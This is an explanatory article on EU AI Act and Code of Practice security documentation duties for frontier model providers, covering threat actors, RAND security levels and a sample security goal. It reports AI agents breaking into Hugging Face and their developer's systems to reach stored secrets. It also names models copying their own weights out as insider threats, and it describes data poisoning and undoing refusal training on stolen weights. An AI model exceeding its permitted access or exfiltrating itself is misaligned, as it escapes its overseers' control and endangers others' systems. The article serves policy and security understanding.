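# Security documentation requirements for general-purpose AI model providers

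## What security documentation is and what it protects

Security documentation for a general-purpose AI model is a provider's written account of how it protects the model from theft, tampering and leaks. A general-purpose AI model learns from broad data and can do many different tasks, so companies can build it into many products. The provider is the company that develops the model and places it on the market under its own name. Companies have long written security rules for their own staff, but since 2025 governments have begun to require providers of the most capable models to write such an account for outsiders too. The European Union has the most detailed rules, set out in the AI Act and a Code of Practice that the European Commission released in July 2025. Providers can choose to follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. California, New York and Illinois have passed their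 own laws.

A provider that follows the Code first names the attackers it means to stop, then lists its safeguards, many of which would suit any careful company. Security Management's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers* lists strong passwords, a guest network separate from the work network, email filters against phishing, rules on removable media, and regular software updates. Other safeguards make sense only for AI. The Code's security chapter, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, includes a register of every device that stores a copy of the model, and isolated environments that keep a model from copying itself out of the company. The provider then has to argue that its safeguards are enough to stop the attackers it named. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, offers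 companies a template for such a document, in which the heading "Mitigation effectiveness" comes directly after "Security mitigations", the Code's term for security measures.

Real documents can be much less detailed than the template. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise of controls that would make theft of its model "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". The promise takes effect only once the developer sees evidence that its models have become proficient at certain dangerous tasks. The evaluation gave the developer 0% on whether its security commitments had quantitative thresholds. An outsider can learn what the company intends but cannot tell when it has met that goal.

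Security documentation exists because outsiders cannot easily check a provider's security for themselves. A customer can try out a chatbot but cannot test how well its servers are protected. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) states that the way developers build and safeguard the most advanced systems remains largely opaque to users, insurers, investors and policymakers. This matters more because a break-in can harm people outside the company. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, points out that AI companies have always had a commercial motive to guard their models, but that the models may come to matter for national security, in which case one security team's idiosyncratic judgement can have consequences far beyond the firm. The law therefore requires a written account that someone can compare with the facts.

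### The three assets

Model weights ("model parameters" in the Code) are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are the result of everything the provider spent on data, research and computing power. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Anyone rebuilding such weights would face similar costs, but a thief who copies them needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training began) and the computing power to run the model. An attacker might work out the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a US cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

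The thief also escapes most of the provider's safeguards. Filters on what users type and what the model answers, monitoring, and limits on who may have an account all run on the provider's servers, so they aren't copied with the weights. Other safeguards are inside the weights, chiefly the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds the weights can undo this by training the model further on harmful examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen weights could end up with no safeguards at all, in the hands of people free of the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that restrain a company. A thief might even find a version that was never trained to refuse, since the Code calls for providers to give their safety testers the version with the fewest safeguards, and to guard against the risk that this access creates.

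Nobody can take back a stolen model. A provider can fix a flaw in a model on its own servers for every user at once, but the fix does not reach a stolen copy. If the thief posts the weights online, hosting sites can delete them, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it or post it again. For the same reason, security measures serve no purpose once a provider itself publishes the weights, and the Code requires them only until the weights are publicly available for download or the provider has securely deleted them.

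The *International AI Safety Report* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked and could not be recovered, and cited press accounts about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. With so few public cases, the argument for these rules rests mainly on what a theft would make possible. The public record may also be incomplete, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice.

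An attacker can also alter the weights without stealing them. Overwriting the file could change how the model behaves for every customer who relies on it.

Developers scrape much of their training data (the text, images and other material from which a model learns) from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so, as RAND notes, they have less exclusive control over it. Stolen data can still help a rival build a similar model, and a leak can expose private or licensed material. Tampering is probably a greater worry than theft or leaks. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists data poisoning among the risks that distinguish AI from ordinary software. Poisoning is hard to detect after training because the weights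 are exactly what the training run produced, with no later break-in or alteration to find.

The third asset is infrastructure: the data centres, chips, networks, accounts and software with which a provider trains and runs its models. Infrastructure is valuable to thieves in itself. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of trade secrets for the benefit of China, including custom hardware designs and software for advanced AI training. More often, attackers use infrastructure to reach something else. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of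 Hugging Face's production servers. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets, which are passwords and digital keys that may each open a further system. The case also shows why the Code counts AI models among its "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and infiltrators.

The techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train are also valuable, but fall largely outside these three. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is about this know-how. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power that language models needed for a given performance roughly every eight months. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and can be disclosed in conversation. The security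 measures listed in the Code focus on weights, networks, premises and training data, and protect know-how only incidentally.

Security specialists classify harm to any of these assets by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read or copy the asset, integrity means that nobody can alter it without permission, and availability means that it works when its rightful users need it. Most of the Code's measures protect confidentiality by stopping people from reaching or copying the weights. A few, such as the check of training data for signs of tampering, protect integrity, and the Code barely addresses availability. This emphasis fits the purpose of the rules, since an outage inconveniences customers but does not give anyone new access to a dangerous model.

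### From attacker to evidence

A list of safeguards is of little use to a reader unless the provider explains what they are meant to achieve. RAND asks for a shared understanding of "how an organization's security measures translate into actual security". A useful document provides this by identifying an attacker with a given level of skill, money and access (RAND's five security levels grade defences by the strongest attacker each should stop). It then states the objective, which is the result that would frustrate this attacker, describes the measure meant to achieve it, and gives evidence that the measure is in place and works.

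Multi-factor authentication, for example, serves the Code's objective of "prevention of unauthorised network access". It requires employees to sign in with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a tap on a physical key. If the attacker is a criminal gang that sends staff links to fake login pages, someone will eventually enter a real password, but the password alone won't get the gang onto the company's network.

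Security documents tend to differ in the quality of their evidence. The claim "We use multi-factor login" can be true of nearly every account while one forgotten test account lets attackers in. A reader would learn more from a list of exempt accounts, or from a report by hired testers who tried to get in with a stolen password. For software that can reach unreleased weights, the Code repeats the multi-factor login requirement and adds a check, at least every six months, of who has permission to use that software. The dated results of those checks are fairly modest evidence, but an auditor can compare them with the company's actual list of accounts.

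A security measure that stops one attacker may be useless against another. A second login step, for example, won't stop an engineer who already has permission to handle the weights. The Code's measures against insiders like her include background checks and a limit on how many people have direct access. Readers therefore can't judge a login system unless the documentation says which attackers it is meant to stop.

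In practice, the objective also needs to be stated because a provider may replace a measure on the Code's list with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the replacement. If the Code only listed measures, the provider and the regulator could not discuss whether the replacement achieves the same objective.

### Being secure, documenting it and publishing it

The rules contain three separate duties, which public discussion often confuses. The first is to be secure. Companies that sign the Code commit to "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their models and physical infrastructure. This puts into practice what *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes as an explicit obligation in Article 55 of the AI Act to protect models from unauthorised access, release or theft. The second duty is to document that security for the regulator, which has a right to the written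 account. Under the Code, the provider describes its security in a Model Report, which it gives to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. The third duty is to publish, and here the Code requires much less. Providers publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", the large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause.

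A provider can satisfy one of these duties and fail another. It might have excellent security but not document it, or honestly document weak security that leaves its model at risk. A provider whose public summary is two vague paragraphs may still have sent the regulator everything the Code requires, so a vague summary is poor evidence of bad security.

Different readers need different things from security documentation. The AI Office needs details to decide whether a provider is keeping its commitments. An auditor, an independent examiner who compares the documents with the company's systems, needs even more, including interviews with staff and access to internal records. A bank or hospital that builds a product on the model wants to know whether its supplier is reliable, and will usually accept a competent reviewer's conclusion. Members of the public, including researchers and journalists,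 mostly want to compare companies and hold them to their promises.

The details a regulator needs are often the ones an attacker would want. For example, the register of every device and location that stores a copy of the weights is one of the most useful documents for a regulator checking whether a provider has lost track of any copies, and for a thief looking for one to steal. The same is true of a testers' report that describes a vulnerability the company has not yet fixed. Much other security information is harmless to disclose. Attackers gain nothing from reading that a large technology company uses multi-factor login, and companies that refuse to disclose even that are hard to defend on security grounds.

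The Code gives different readers different versions. The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and must handle it under the AI Act's confidentiality rules. The public summary may leave out whatever would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regrets how little this leaves for public scrutiny. The objection has force, because readers of the summary cannot tell whether something was left out to protect a good safeguard or to hide a bad one.

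Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential and would have independent auditors read them on everyone's behalf. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full audit report, and outsiders would get a shortened or redacted one. Gekker and colleagues, three of whom work for Irregular, a firm that sells such audits, also want protocols for auditing AI companies. This priority ranked seventh in importance in their consultation of more than 20 leaders and experts. They disclose that their recommendations could expand the firm's market. The problem they address is real, but this commercial interest is a reason to examine their proposal closely.

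Confidential review of security documentation creates its own risk because it gathers several companies' secrets in one place. Gekker and colleagues warn that a breach of a system for sharing security incident reports among AI companies could increase the risks the system was meant to reduce. The same must be true of a regulator's archive of unredacted Model Reports, from which an intruder would learn how each provider defends its weights.

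## What the EU AI Act itself requires

Model Reports come from the Code, and the AI Act does not mention them. The Act requires providers to keep technical documentation on their models, and requires a smaller group of them to protect their models from attack, but its list of what the documentation must contain does not include security. In practice, providers still describe their security to the regulator, because other articles require them to demonstrate compliance, let the Commission demand information, and set fines for withholding information or supplying incorrect information.

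### The technical documentation

Article 53 (European Commission, official online text) applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, with an exemption for some open-source models. The provider must draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give separate information to companies that build the model into their own products. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

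Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The provider must describe the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, licence and release date. The documentation must also explain how the provider designed and trained the model, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy were used. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must add its evaluation methods and results and explain how the software components fit together. Where applicable, it must also describe its adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

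None of these entries covers protecting model weights, controlling access to them, or securing data centres. The "infrastructure" they mention is what a customer needs to build the model into a product. The entry on training data comes closest because it includes measures to detect unsuitable data sources, and a provider could describe its checks for poisoned data there.

Annex IV, the Act's documentation list for high-risk AI systems, includes the entry "cybersecurity measures put in place". Annex XI, the corresponding list for general-purpose AI models, has no such entry, whether by choice or by oversight. The Commission could add one without a new law, because Article 53 empowers it to amend the annex as technology develops, though Parliament or the Council of member states could block the change. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 law that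 amended many parts of the Act, left Annex XI unchanged.

### The cybersecurity duty

The security duty is in Article 55, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Under paragraph 1(d), the provider must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The provision does not define "adequate", specify which attackers to protect against, or require a written record. Neighbouring provisions do require providers to document their adversarial testing and to "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents.

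More detail appears in recital 115, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. It names these threats:

- accidental leakage of the model
- unauthorised releases
- circumvention of safety measures
- cyberattacks
- unauthorised access
- theft of the model

The recital suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets" through means such as operational security measures, cybersecurity policies, established technical solutions, and controls on digital and physical access.

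Courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot create an obligation that the articles lack. Under recital 115, protection "should" take account of the threats, and the safeguards "could" help. *Regulating AI Agents* attributes these threats to Article 55, but they appear only in the recital. The Commission therefore could not rely on recital 115 alone against a provider that leaves its training data unprotected. It would have to argue that the model's protection is not "adequate" under Article 55(1)(d) if its data can be tampered with. That argument would be easier to make about weights, which are the model itself, than about data sets or algorithms, which paragraph 1(d) does not mention.

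The duty begins well before release. Recital 115 extends protection, "if appropriate", to the model's entire lifecycle. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) reports that, for the Commission, the lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training. Partly trained weights would then need protection too. Under recital 114, the duty applies whether the provider offers the model on its own or inside a product.

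### How the duty leads to documents

Article 55 gives providers three ways to show that they comply. They may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published, or follow such a standard once one exists. A provider that does neither must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that such a provider must argue that its means are adequate. A company probably couldn't do this for the security of its weights without describing that security in writing. A provider that refuses to sign the Code would therefore still have to write this documentation, but without an agreed outline to follow.

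The three routes differ in how much legal protection they give. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the Commission assumes the provider meets its obligations and has to show otherwise if it disagrees. The presumption covers only what the standard covers. If a standard covered access to weights but not the physical security of data centres, the provider would still have to prove compliance on physical security some other way.

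The Code brings no such presumption. Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect". A signatory can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still find its security inadequate. The Commission must, however, take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The AI Office also promised that, for the year from August 2025, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented all their commitments as acting in good faith.

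The Omnibus also changed the Code's official status. The Commission could previously approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision that puts a law into effect. Under the new Article 56, the Commission instead assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes the result, after taking "utmost account" of the views of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved code of practice", which could confuse providers because the Commission no longer approves codes. Recital 41 of the Omnibus makes it fairly clear that providers are meant to be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

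Article 56 is also the part of the Act that comes closest to calling for security documentation. The AI Office and the Board must aim to have codes cover measures for managing systemic risks, "including the documentation thereof". This instruction applies to the officials who oversee the drafting of a code and does not bind providers directly.

The Commission's power to request information binds providers directly. Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documentation that a provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, or "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. The second category closes most of the gap in Annex XI. If a provider has no document on who can access its weights, the Commission can ask and set a deadline for the answer. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, and mention the fines for a wrong answer. Before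 sending it, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Lawyers may reply on a provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible if the reply is incomplete or misleading.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for providers with a turnover above EUR 500 million, so a company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could face a fine of up to EUR 600 million. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must give the provider a chance to respond before deciding. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

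A provider can be fined for weak security, which infringes Article 55, for failing to answer an information request, or for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Refusing a request is enough on its own for a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For security, the two information-request grounds may prove easier to enforce than the duty itself, because a company's own records can disprove a false answer to a specific question, while lawyers can dispute the meaning of "adequate" for years.

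The European Commission says that, in addition to imposing fines, it can require measures to reduce risk, demand access to a model for evaluation, or ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. None of these powers lets it enter a data centre. The Omnibus lets the AI Office enter business premises in the EU, examine records and question staff, but only when it supervises AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company has built on its own model. The Article 55 duty concerns the model itself, so the Commission must rely largely on what providers tell it about their security.

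Articles 53 and 55 require the authorities to follow the confidentiality rules of Article 78 for everything they obtain under those two articles, including trade secrets. A provider can't refuse to document something merely because it is secret.

### Which models the rules cover, and from when

The rules apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not the company is based in the EU. Under the rough test in the Commission's FAQ, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a hundred times that amount. A provider whose model falls between the two thresholds normally has to keep the Annex XI documentation but has no cybersecurity duty under Article 55.

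The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the upper threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that postponed its security work hoping for an exemption would already be in breach.

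The European Commission may also apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold by designating it as posing systemic risk, based on its tested capabilities, number of users, access to tools or other criteria. Companies that adapt someone else's model rarely become providers. The Commission considers them providers only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

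Open-source models get a limited exemption. If the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider publishes the weights along with information on architecture and use, Article 53 waives the requirements to prepare technical documentation and to inform companies building on the model. The Commission adds that the provider must not charge for the model. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk or to the duties in Article 55. A company that plans to publish the weights of such a model must therefore protect them until publication. Under the Code, the security measures end when the weights are published. The Act has no such rule, but its requirement of "adequate" protection could allow the same result.

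The date the duties start to apply depends on when the provider placed the model on the EU market. For models released since 2 August 2025, the duties applied from release, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of earlier models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The extra time probably matters less for security than for other duties, because a company is likely to keep old and new weights on much the same servers.

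The Omnibus left all of these dates unchanged, so it did not delay the security requirements for general-purpose models. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and gave some providers until December 2026 to label AI-generated content.

### Models used only inside the company

The Act covers providers that place a general-purpose model on the market, but companies also use models that they have not released and may never release. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available within OpenAI for six months before its public release. This matters for security because a company's unreleased model may be its most capable and the most attractive to thieves.

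If the company eventually releases the model, there is less to dispute, because the duty to manage its risks then also covers its development. The case is harder if the company never releases the model. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) raises this case in connection with the break-in at Hugging Face. By OpenAI's account, an "internal-only research model" played the largest confirmed part in that break-in.

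The case for covering such models rests mainly on recital 97. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as placed on the market if the provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A model used for purely internal processes is exempt only if the process is not essential to a product or service for others, the process does not affect people's rights, and the model does not have systemic risk. Pistillo adds that the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". If a company gives engineers in its Paris office a coding assistant built on an unreleased model with systemic risk, then on this reading it has put the assistant into service, the model counts as placed on the market, and Article 55 applies.

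Opponents can cite the Act's articles. According to the law firm Freshfields, a provider places a model on the market when it first makes it available "in the course of a commercial activity", and giving a model to a company's own engineers does not obviously meet that test. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(6) also exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. The argument from recital 97 is weaker still because a recital cannot extend a law beyond its articles.

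Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, another law firm's guide, answers "Generally, no" to whether the Act covers internal use. That may be sound advice for most companies, but the guide mentions only the conditions on essential services and people's rights, not the one on systemic risk. The Commission's FAQ also omits it, so even the regulator's own publications don't give providers of the largest models a consistent answer.

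Pistillo considers the question open but proposes a way to reconcile the provisions. The Act would not cover research and testing before a company starts using a model internally, but it would cover the internal use itself, unless the company developed and used the model only for scientific research. This reading seems sensible, but it is hard to apply when a company uses a model to help design its next commercial model, because that research has a commercial purpose.

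The case for coverage is strongest when the internal model supports a public product, for example by screening a chatbot's conversations for misuse. Even Weil accepts that internal use counts if it is essential to a service. The case is weakest for a research model that only staff outside the EU use and that contributes to no product. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer. Until it does, a provider can use the narrower reading to argue for leaving its most capable model out of what it gives the AI Office.

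## Stating which attackers a model is protected against

Article 55 of the AI Act does not specify which attackers a provider must stop. Under Measure 6.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each signatory to the Code must define a Security Goal that specifies the attackers ("threat actors") it intends its security measures to stop.

The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and any "other expected threat actors". The provider must also take into account its models' current and expected capabilities. A more capable model is worth more to a thief and could do more harm if stolen, so the goal should become more demanding as models improve. Expected capabilities matter because strong security takes a long time to build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may one day need the highest levels of protection to start planning secure buildings, staff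 vetting and supplier checks now, even if the work will take years. The Code lets providers phase in their measures as capabilities grow, but a company that waits until its model is dangerous will not have the slowest measures in place in time.

### The Code's minimum

The Code's glossary defines outsiders ("non-state external threats") as attackers with roughly the resources of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who work for several months on a single operation, with a budget of up to EUR 1 million. They already have extensive attack infrastructure but no access to the company when they begin. A ransomware gang that targets one AI company for half a year would fit this description.

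Insiders start with access to something sensitive. The Code's examples include senior managers, researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company. The term also covers AI models and systems, so a model that copies its own weights out of the company is an insider. Accidental leaks count too, such as a researcher uploading weights to a public folder.

An AI agent can be an insider at one company and an outsider at another. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were insiders at OpenAI, whose systems they also entered, but outsiders at Hugging Face. The Code's definition of outsiders does not mention AI and measures an attacker's strength by number of people. A provider that wants its security goal to cover another company's runaway agents should therefore mention such agents explicitly.

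Providers can add attackers to this minimum but can't remove any. The glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum a term requires, so a provider can't leave out insiders even if it trusts its staff.

### RAND's five categories of attacker

The Code's definition of outsiders follows RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, almost word for word. The Code also lists the report as guidance that providers can compare their measures with. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at leading AI companies, and then sorted attacks into five categories by the resources behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused the categories unchanged in 2026.

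| Category | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | SL1 |
| 2. Opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal | SL2 |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major | SL3 |
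| 4. Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and the like | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast, with state support | SL4 |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Built by a state over decades | SL5 |

The figures for category three describe its outside attackers. Insiders have far less money and expertise, but they have access.

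Each security level describes a system that can probably stop attackers in the matching category, and includes all the measures of the levels below it. To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND first listed 38 attack routes in nine groups, ranging from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Experts then scored how feasible each route was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company with basic security. RAND generally placed the defence against a route at the lowest level where the route scored above 1, and adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts.

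Eight of the routes are probably infeasible for the first three categories but feasible for the fourth or fifth, so some defences are needed only against the strongest attackers. For example, SL4 is the first level to include protecting stored weights against eavesdropping on the signals that electronic equipment gives off. The experts agreed more about the first three categories than about the last two, so SL3 is better supported than the levels above it.

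RAND put insiders in the same category as crime syndicates because defending robustly against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. SL3 includes both sets of measures. SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

### How the Code's minimum compares

The Code's minimum closely matches RAND's third category, with some differences at the edges.

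| | RAND's third category | The Code's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' skills | Ten experienced professionals | The same |
| Outsiders' time | Several months | The same |
| Outsiders' budget | Up to $1 million | Up to EUR 1 million |
| Outsiders' infrastructure | Major, already in place | The same |
| Outsiders' access at the start | None | None |
| Small operations by states | Covered if they fit the figures above | Not covered |
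| Human insiders | Covered | Covered |
| AI models as insiders | Not mentioned | Covered |
| Accidental leaks | Not mentioned | Covered |

RAND defines its categories by attackers' resources, and the names are only examples, so a state agency that assigned ten people and $1 million to an operation would fall into category three. The Code's definition excludes this agency because it covers only "non-state actors". This matters little in practice, because defences that stop ten criminals should also stop ten equally skilled officials. The Code's additions to RAND's definition matter more, because they require a company to consider whether its own model might copy itself out of the company's systems.

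### States and other attackers left to the provider

The Code does not require providers to name states as potential attackers. States come under "other expected threat actors", and the Code does not specify who must expect them or on what evidence. The phrase also has to cover a criminal group or rival company that spends EUR 5 million on an attack.

States can do far more than the attackers the Code sets as a minimum. Category four has ten times the people and money of category three. These figures understate the gap because, as RAND points out, states build tools and infrastructure once and reuse them many times, so an additional operation costs them much less than it would cost someone starting from nothing.

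A leading provider would find it hard to argue that it does not expect states to attack. RAND estimates that the most cyber-capable nations can carry out category-four operations more than 100 times a year, and the weights of the most advanced models are an obvious target. The rules of interpretation in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, in the chapter whose drafting Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led, also require signatories to read every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. A provider whose model could help someone build a biological weapon could hardly serve that purpose if it ignored the best-equipped attackers. The case for expecting state attacks is weaker for a company whose model only just exceeds the Act's threshold, since a state would have less reason to spend $10 million on stealing it.

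The best argument for leaving states out of the minimum is that companies may be unable to stop them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied the protection of AI know-how, which is harder to guard than weights, and found that defending it at the top two levels would probably reshape how a company works. Some of the measures might be impossible without government help. If the Code made every signatory promise to stop the most capable states, many could not keep that promise.

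The minimum does cover one common method of state espionage, recruiting insiders. An engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service is still an insider, so the provider must plan for her. The provider does not have to plan for technical help the service might give her unless its security goal covers state attackers.

### Models that are exempt, and when the duty ends

A model is exempt from all the Code's security requirements, including the Security Goal, if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model because a more capable one is available for free.

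The exemption covers more models as downloadable ones improve. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber ability in 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* put the gap at four months, but about seven months on a simulated 32-step network attack. The Institute warned that it could not predict from its results whether downloadable models would match the latest advances. If they do, and if other abilities follow the same pattern, a leading model could become exempt within a year of its release.

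The Code does not explain how to judge whether one model is "inferior" to another, so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that is worse than a downloadable one at most tasks but better at designing pathogens. Elsewhere, the Code treats one model as no riskier than another only if it scores the same or lower on benchmarks of both general and dangerous capabilities. A careful provider could apply that stricter test here, since a model that fails it is probably still worth stealing.

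The exemption also does not account for some reasons to protect a weaker model. Customers may still rely on it, so an attacker who alters its weights could harm them. Its weights can also reveal some techniques the company used to build it and may still use in better models. Article 55 has no such exemption, so a provider that stopped protecting the model altogether would have to persuade the Commission that this was "adequate".

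For other models, the duty ends only when the provider publishes or securely deletes the weights, so withdrawing a model from sale is not enough if a copy remains on a backup server. Publishing one version probably does not end the duty for the others, because the Code recognises that a model may have several versions. Suppose a company publishes a model that refuses dangerous requests but keeps a version that answers them. Outsiders still cannot download the second version, and it is probably at least as capable as the published one, so it would not be exempt.

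### A weak goal and a checkable one

Suppose a company called Larkfield is training one model in two data centres it leases from another firm. Its first draft of a Security Goal reads: "Larkfield protects its models with industry-leading security."

This draft does not meet Measure 6.1 because it names no attackers. It compares Larkfield's security with that of its competitors, which may be poor and which Larkfield probably doesn't know in detail. Almost any set of measures would be consistent with the draft, so no test could show that Larkfield had failed to do what it describes.

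A second draft is longer:

> Until Larkfield publishes or securely deletes the model's weights, it aims to stop three kinds of attacker from copying or altering them at either data centre, in its offices, or in transit between sites. The first is an outside group of ten experienced professionals with several months, EUR 1 million and their own attack infrastructure, but no access at the start. The second is any one employee, contractor or member of the data centres' staff, including system administrators. The third is the model itself and any other AI agent running on Larkfield's systems. Larkfield also aims to prevent accidental leaks. The goal does not yet cover larger operations by states, but Larkfield will extend it to RAND's category four before it trains a model in the next risk tier of its Framework, which it expects to do in the second half of 2027.

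The last sentence uses work that Larkfield has to do anyway. The Code requires a provider's Framework to define tiers of risk, outline the security needed at each, and estimate when the provider's models will reach a higher tier.

The second draft lets a reader test each of Larkfield's measures. The data centres' technicians, for example, work for the landlord but can open the cabinets that hold Larkfield's machines. Because the goal lists these technicians, an auditor can ask what would happen if one of them walked out with a storage drive. The measure meets this part of the goal if Larkfield has encrypted the drive and keeps the key where the technician can't reach it, but fails if the key is on the same drive. Under the first draft, Larkfield and its landlord could each have assumed that the other was dealing with the problem.

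A checkable goal can still be too low. If Larkfield's current model is already dangerous, the AI Office might object that 2027 is too late to start defending it against state attackers. It can raise this objection only because the gap is visible in the second draft, whereas the phrase "industry-leading security" would have hidden it.

### The provider's choice of goal

Providers are well placed to choose which attackers to protect against because they know their models and systems best. RAND accepts that companies are right to develop their own view of the threats, since they hold information they cannot responsibly share. But it warns that organisations left to define their own needs can reach "wildly different conceptions" of good security.

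The Code sets a minimum list of attackers that a provider's security goal must cover, but it gives providers little reason to name more. Suppose two companies have identical defences, but only one names states in its goal. If testers show that a state could get in, only that company has missed its goal. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise naming as few attackers as the AI Office will accept. How ambitious the goals are will depend largely on whether the Office is willing to reject weak ones.

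The Code also does not state how reliably a provider must stop the attackers it names. RAND's levels refer to systems that can "likely" thwart an attack, and RAND notes that the chance of a break-in rises with the number of attempts. If a provider's defences stop nine out of ten operations of a certain kind and it faces five independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Two providers could name the same attackers and mean very different levels of protection. A security goal could avoid this by stating how many attempts the defences should withstand.

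### Cheaper attacks

The Code describes outsiders partly by how much they spend, but AI is changing how much an attacker can do with a given budget. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network. The network's design had passed a security review and the testers had not deliberately planted a way in, according to the summary in the Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The two newest models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April 2026, the Institute had concluded only that the best model it had tested could attack small, weakly defended networks.

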